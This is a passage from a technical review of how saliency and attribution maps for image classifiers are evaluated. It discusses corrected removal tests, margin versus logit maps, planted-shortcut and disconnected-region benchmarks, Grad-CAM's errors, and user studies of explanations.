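In the example this is 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, so the correct prediction now counts as a fall. The printed formula uses the sign of the altered input instead of the sign of the amount removed, xᵢ − bᵢ. That would make every score zero when the replacement value is zero, as it was in their experiments, so they probably meant the sign of xᵢ − bᵢ.

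Iselborn and colleagues tested the idea on credit records and on photographs of skin lesions, with a linear model and a neural network for each. The gradient exactly describes how a linear model responds to small changes, yet it scored about as low as random attributions on the ordinary test. With the correction, the gradient scored substantially better than the other methods on the linear models. The ordinary test favoured methods such as Integrated Gradients, which describe the difference from a baseline. They recommend reporting both scores, since the two kinds of method explain different things.

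The corrected test also takes less compute than Infidelity, an older measure for gradients that adds random noise to the input and compares the actual change in the output with the predicted one. Infidelity needed 640 evaluations of the network per image. The corrected test has no random element, needed 40 evaluations, and was typically ten times as fast.

The correction works less well on images, where the test replaces many pixels at once. Iselborn and colleagues add up the attributions and the changes in each group of pixels before taking the signs of the sums. If half the pixels in a patch get brighter and half get darker, the summed change is a poor guide to what the gradient predicts. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its own change before adding would avoid this, at least for small changes. The correction also doesn't address images that look unlike the training data.

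Their skin-lesion classifier had only two classes, malignant and benign, so no third class could interfere. With more classes, the output in the formula would have to be the margin over a fixed competing class.

### A removal test for a margin

A removal test bears on a claim about a margin if it has the following features:

1. The tester names the competitor before removing anything and records the margin over it at every step, along with the network's current label.
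2. The test separately hides regions with positive, negative and near-zero values. The margin should fall, rise and stay about the same.
3. Random regions of the same size and shape serve as a control.
4. The test uses several fills, including one that played no part in computing the map, and starts with small regions.
5. Every method explains the same margin, and the score respects the signs of its map.

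Eriksson and colleagues' blurring test on bird photographs comes fairly close, but it had no random control and split each image into only two parts, positive and negative.

It also did not single out regions that support both classes equally, like the beagle's body. Those regions would best distinguish the two kinds of explanation. In a map of the beagle logit, the body is the most important part of the picture, but a map of the margin over the foxhound implies that hiding the body should not change the margin.

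## Tests in which the features the model uses are known

A removal test checks a map against how a network's output changes on damaged pictures. Researchers can also control in advance which parts of a picture a network uses. They either train it on pictures containing a planted mark that it must use to be accurate, or cut connections so that part of the picture cannot affect the output. A good map should highlight the mark in the first case and leave the disconnected part blank in the second. Sarpong and Commey point out that a planted shortcut provides ground truth about the model, which human annotations alone cannot.

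The studies in this section all tested maps of a single class or score. No published study seems to have tested margin maps on planted features, so the implications of these results for margins have to be worked out case by case.

### Forcing a network to use a planted feature

A network may ignore a mark added to a picture and use the original object instead. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, address this by reassigning the labels. In a two-class task, each picture keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other label. The expected accuracy of a classifier that ignores the mark is then at most the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5, the original picture carries no information about the reassigned label, so a network with 95 per cent accuracy must be using the mark.

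One study trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of similar bird species, altering the pictures of one class with a blur, a brightness change, a hue shift, noise or a watermark. Seventy per cent of the networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, so nearly all of their attribution should lie inside the altered region. None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69 per cent of its attribution in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image on average. A random map would have placed about 40 per cent there.

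The maps were often more accurate when a watermark was present than when its absence was the reason for the label. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network checks for the watermark and predicts the other class if there is none. They therefore count the place where a watermark could have been as part of the region a map should highlight. For example, if one class has a watermark at the top and the other at the bottom, a network can classify images from the top edge alone, so a map that highlights an empty top edge may be correct.

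*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses a milder design, with circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds that do not predict the class. Attribution to the background is therefore an error. The reference map covers the whole shape, but the network may recognise a triangle by one corner, so a map that covers only part of the shape is not necessarily wrong.

### What two-class tests imply for margins

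Zhou and colleagues' networks had only two classes, which brings their maps closer to margin maps than it may seem. If a two-class network has one output, that output is already the log-odds. If it has two, ordinary training keeps the average of the two output weight vectors close to zero, as described earlier, so the logits end up roughly opposite:

z(a) ≈ −z(b), and therefore z(a) − z(b) ≈ 2 z(a)

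For a method that is linear in the output, the margin map is then about twice the logit map and highlights the same pixels. The poor results for gradients and SHAP therefore probably apply to margin maps too.

This argument fails with more classes, where similar classes can share evidence. A planted test could separate the two kinds of map. The tester would give each picture a random label A, B or C, then add a round mark to pictures labelled A or B and a square mark to pictures labelled A. Only the square mark distinguishes A from B. A map of A's logit may correctly highlight both marks, but a map of A's margin over B should highlight the square one. The tester can delete the round mark to check whether it affects that margin.

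The closest existing test of a contrastive map is an experiment by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* In each image they stacked two blocks in random order, one with a handwritten digit that determines the class and one with a meaningless square pattern. Gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit, but those of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this fault feature leakage, because the gradient also marks places where digits appear in other images. They proved that it occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the task.

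These gradients came from the predicted class's logit, but a footnote says the results also hold for gradients of the loss. If the loss is cross-entropy and the prediction is correct, the loss gradient is proportional to the log-odds gradient, so both rank the pixels the same way by magnitude. The footnote does not specify which experiments it covers.

Whether leakage counts as unfaithful depends on what the map is supposed to show. Drawing part of a digit over the square pattern might well change the output, and a gradient correctly reflects that sensitivity. A user would still be wrong to conclude that the pattern helped the model classify this image. Subtracting the gradient of a competing class would not help, because the margin is also sensitive there.

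### Watermarks that matter and watermarks that do not

A map that highlights a planted watermark may do so only because watermarks are conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by varying whether the watermark predicted the class during training. They used 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. In one version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each class had it, and a third version had no watermarks. The table shows how well the networks separated cats from dogs, measured as the chance that a network ranked a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat.

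| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark tied to class | Tested with watermark equally common | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to class | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Equally common | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the first network performs much worse when the watermark stops predicting the class, so it clearly uses the watermark as a shortcut. Yet all three networks had similar attribution maps. The five methods used to make the maps were Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a variant with random baselines), two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation). When the watermark was present, its pixels typically received about twice the average attribution, and when it was absent, the same area received about the average. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent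 of the variation in that area's share of attribution. When only the first two kinds were compared, the difference in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent.

The maps also resembled the output of a Laplace filter, which detects edges without using the network. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) similarly warns that an unsigned edge detector can locate objects well without reflecting the model's decision.

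Clark and colleagues conclude that low-level features of the test image largely determine these maps. This is a serious problem for anyone using the maps to look for shortcuts, but it doesn't quite show that they are unfaithful to the model, because a watermark can affect the output without predicting the class. The network trained without watermarks did worse on pictures that had them, so highlighting them may have been correct. Clark and colleagues point out that the network trained with watermarks equally common across classes may use those pixels to compensate for what the watermark hides.

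Clark and colleagues also took absolute values before averaging the colours, so their maps had no signs. If every watermark pixel favours "dog" in one network, while positive and negative pixels cancel in another, the two unsigned maps look the same. A signed margin map could distinguish these networks. It could be tested directly on the same pairs of pictures, with and without the watermark, by comparing the sum of its attributions on the watermark with the change in the margin when the watermark is removed.

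That test would be trivial for Integrated Gradients with the unmarked picture as the baseline. Only the watermark's pixels differ, so completeness guarantees that their attributions add up to the watermark's effect on the margin. A black baseline would make the test informative. It would also expose a problem that Clark and colleagues found when they reversed the colour code, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark. The networks were about as accurate as before, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for the two networks trained with watermarks. It multiplies the gradient by the distance from the baseline, and a baseline of zero now means white, which is close to the watermark's colour.

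A second experiment, which changed the whole image, gave similar results. Clark and colleagues darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. The network trained on them scored 0.97 on such pictures but 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. Every method except Deconvolution gave the lightness channel more attribution when test images were brighter, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training.

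### Regions that cannot affect the output

Cutting connections in the network gives a firmer ground truth, because part of the image then cannot influence the score. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele introduced DiFull, a stricter form of the grid-pointing game. They pass the four pictures of a grid through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own classification head, so no picture can affect another's scores. The top left and bottom right pictures show the same class, which lets the test detect methods that highlight everything typical of the class.

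Gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly, since the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Because that zero is guaranteed, the scores are little evidence that the attribution inside the right picture is correct, which Rao and colleagues acknowledge DiFull cannot test. Grad-CAM and most of its relatives highlighted both pictures of the repeated class.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found the same fault in a single image. They trained a VGG-16 network on ImageNet after permanently removing the connections from the lowest 9 of the 14 rows of the last feature maps. The remaining rows depend on much of the picture, so only its bottom 54 pixel rows, 24 per cent of the area, have no effect on the output. The network's top-five accuracy was 87.0 per cent, compared with 90.4 per cent for an unmasked version.

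They then made pictures with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the disconnected part. The score was the length of the map's values in the disconnected part, divided by the length of the whole map. Grad-CAM scored 22.7 per cent, Score-CAM 19.9 and EigenCAM 51.7. A uniform map would score about 49. HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, scored zero.

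Grad-CAM fails because it averages the gradient over all positions and applies that average at every position. Suppose a feature map has the value 2 at the top and at the bottom, but only the top affects the logits. The gradient at the top is 3 for A's logit and 1 for B's.

| Map | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM for A | 3 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM for B | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM for A minus Grad-CAM for B | 2 | 2 |
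| HiResCAM for A minus HiResCAM for B | 4 | 0 |

The subtracted Grad-CAM map still gives half its attribution to a region that affects neither logit. This false attribution would cancel only if both classes used the feature equally, in which case the feature would not affect the margin. A contrastive Grad-CAM map therefore needs both a competing class and a different way of combining gradients and activations, such as HiResCAM's.

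### When the features of only one class count

In *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues pasted a ball at a random position into every cat picture and left the dog pictures unchanged. An EfficientNet trained on these pictures was 99 per cent accurate on similar pictures but only 74 per cent accurate on pictures without balls. The explanation maps for cat pictures shifted from the cat to the ball, as they should. The maps for dog pictures still mostly highlighted the dog, about as much as they did for a network trained without balls.

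A removal test gave a different result for the dogs. The researchers replaced the highest-ranked patches with noise and measured how much the network's score for the class fell on average. All the networks in the table classified the pictures with balls.

| Training | Pictures | Grad-CAM | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Random patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With balls | Cats | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
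| With balls | Dogs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Without balls | Cats | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Without balls | Dogs | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Hiding the highlighted parts of a dog had no effect on the network trained with balls, so that network apparently output "dog" whenever it detected no ball. Even the network trained without balls depended mainly on one class, the dogs.

Suppose a ball adds 4 to the cat logit, the dog logit is always 1, and nothing else affects either logit. A cat picture with a ball then has a margin of 3 for "cat". Its margin map should put +4 on the ball, and the remaining −1 comes from the dog logit's constant term. A dog picture without a ball has a margin of 1 for "dog", all of it from the constant. The correct map for this picture is blank if the baseline is a black image, because the black image has the same margin.

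With a picture of a cat and a ball as the baseline, the margin for "dog" rises from −3 for the baseline to 1 for the dog picture. The map should assign these 4 points to the place where the baseline had its ball. But the balls appeared at random positions, so another baseline would put the points somewhere else. "There is no ball" explains this decision better than any heat map. Pasting a ball into the dog picture would confirm this explanation, but a removal test cannot, because the dog picture has no ball to remove.

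The dog maps may have looked sensible because the localisation scores measure only the share of a map's total that lies on the dog. If a map's values add up to 0.01 and four fifths of that lies on the dog, the score is 0.8, and rescaling the map for display makes the dog bright. Printing the map's total next to the margin would show that the highlighted pixels account for almost none of the margin.

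### Which errors subtraction cancels

Subtracting the competitor's map would remove the false dog only if both maps contained it equally. If a region really adds 3 to the winner's logit and 1 to the competitor's, it adds 2 to the margin.

| Error in the maps | Winner's map | Competitor's map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 added to both | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 added to the winner's only | 7 | 1 | 6 |
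| Both multiplied by 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

An edge detector causes the first kind of error when it adds the same outline to every class's map, and subtracting one class's map from another removes the outline. The clearest example of shared content is in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, where the plain LRP maps showed both a zebra and an elephant whichever class they explained. But if two maps are identical, their difference is blank, even when the network separates the classes easily.

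The colour-code problem is of the last kind. The distance from the baseline multiplies the gradients of both logits, so a bright region remains exaggerated after subtraction. In a two-class network with roughly opposite logits, a linear method's errors are roughly opposite too, and subtraction doubles them along with the correct values. Unsigned maps of two such logits are nearly identical, so subtracting one from the other would erase almost everything.

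### Can people use the explanations?

No study seems to have asked people to use a margin map to predict a network's choice or find a planted shortcut. The results for single-class maps are discouraging. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw LRP maps predicted a network's output correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, but they did worse than chance on images that the network misclassified.

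*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) describes a task that would suit a margin map. Participants guessed which of two labels a ResNet-50 had given a picture. One was the true label, and the other was the network's incorrect prediction or, if the network was correct, its second-ranked label. But the map they saw highlighted what influenced the network's decision in general, without reference to the other label. *InfoDisent* (2024) showed people explanations for the two most activated classes together, and these people did significantly better than chance at understanding the model's decision. Those explanations consisted of typical image parts for each class, so the result does not show whether subtracting maps helps.

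In *SCOUT*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2020) used contrastive maps to teach people to distinguish two kinds of warbler. They made each map by multiplying the predicted class's map by an inverted map of the competitor and by a map of the network's confidence. All the participants answered "don't know" beforehand. After ten pairs of pictures, people who saw the highlighted regions were right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for those who saw the whole pictures and 60 per cent for those who saw random regions. The maps evidently highlighted useful differences between the birds, but the experiment does not show that people understood the network, because an ornithologist's drawing could highlight such differences too.

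Goyal and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their feature swaps. Participants scored 78.8 per cent with the swaps, 74.3 per cent with Grad-CAM and 71.1 per cent with no explanation. The advantage over Grad-CAM could easily be due to chance. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a few papers that test counterfactual explanations of images on users.

The best test of whether people can find a planted bias is *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* by Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022). They generated pictures of two block-shaped animals that differ mainly in the position of their legs, and made colour and block shape partly predictive of the animal too. Their classifier turns an image into features z with an invertible network and computes a single score w·z + b, which for two classes is the log-odds. Adding αw to z raises the score by α‖w‖²,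 and running the network backwards turns the new features into a picture. This needs no separate generator, which avoids one of the main objections to counterfactual images.

Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. One group saw these counterfactuals, another saw parts of images that matched automatically discovered concepts, and a third saw only ordinary pictures sorted by the classifier's score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among the 192 people who gave valid responses.

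| Explanation | All attributes | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 |

Counterfactuals made the colour bias much easier to find, but overall they did not differ significantly from sorted pictures. Concept explanations gave worse results than guessing, partly because the highlighted region, as in any heat map, did not show which of its properties mattered.

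The counterfactuals did worse on the background because they changed its colour very slightly, which some participants took as a sign that it mattered. Sixt and colleagues counted that answer as wrong. But changing the background alone flipped 2.6 per cent of the classifier's decisions, not far below the 3.9 per cent for block shape, which they counted as relevant. Changing the block shape moved the score in a fairly consistent direction, while changing the background could move it either way. The background is therefore not part of the classifier's general bias, but it is part of the reason for the decision on a picture whose label it flipped.
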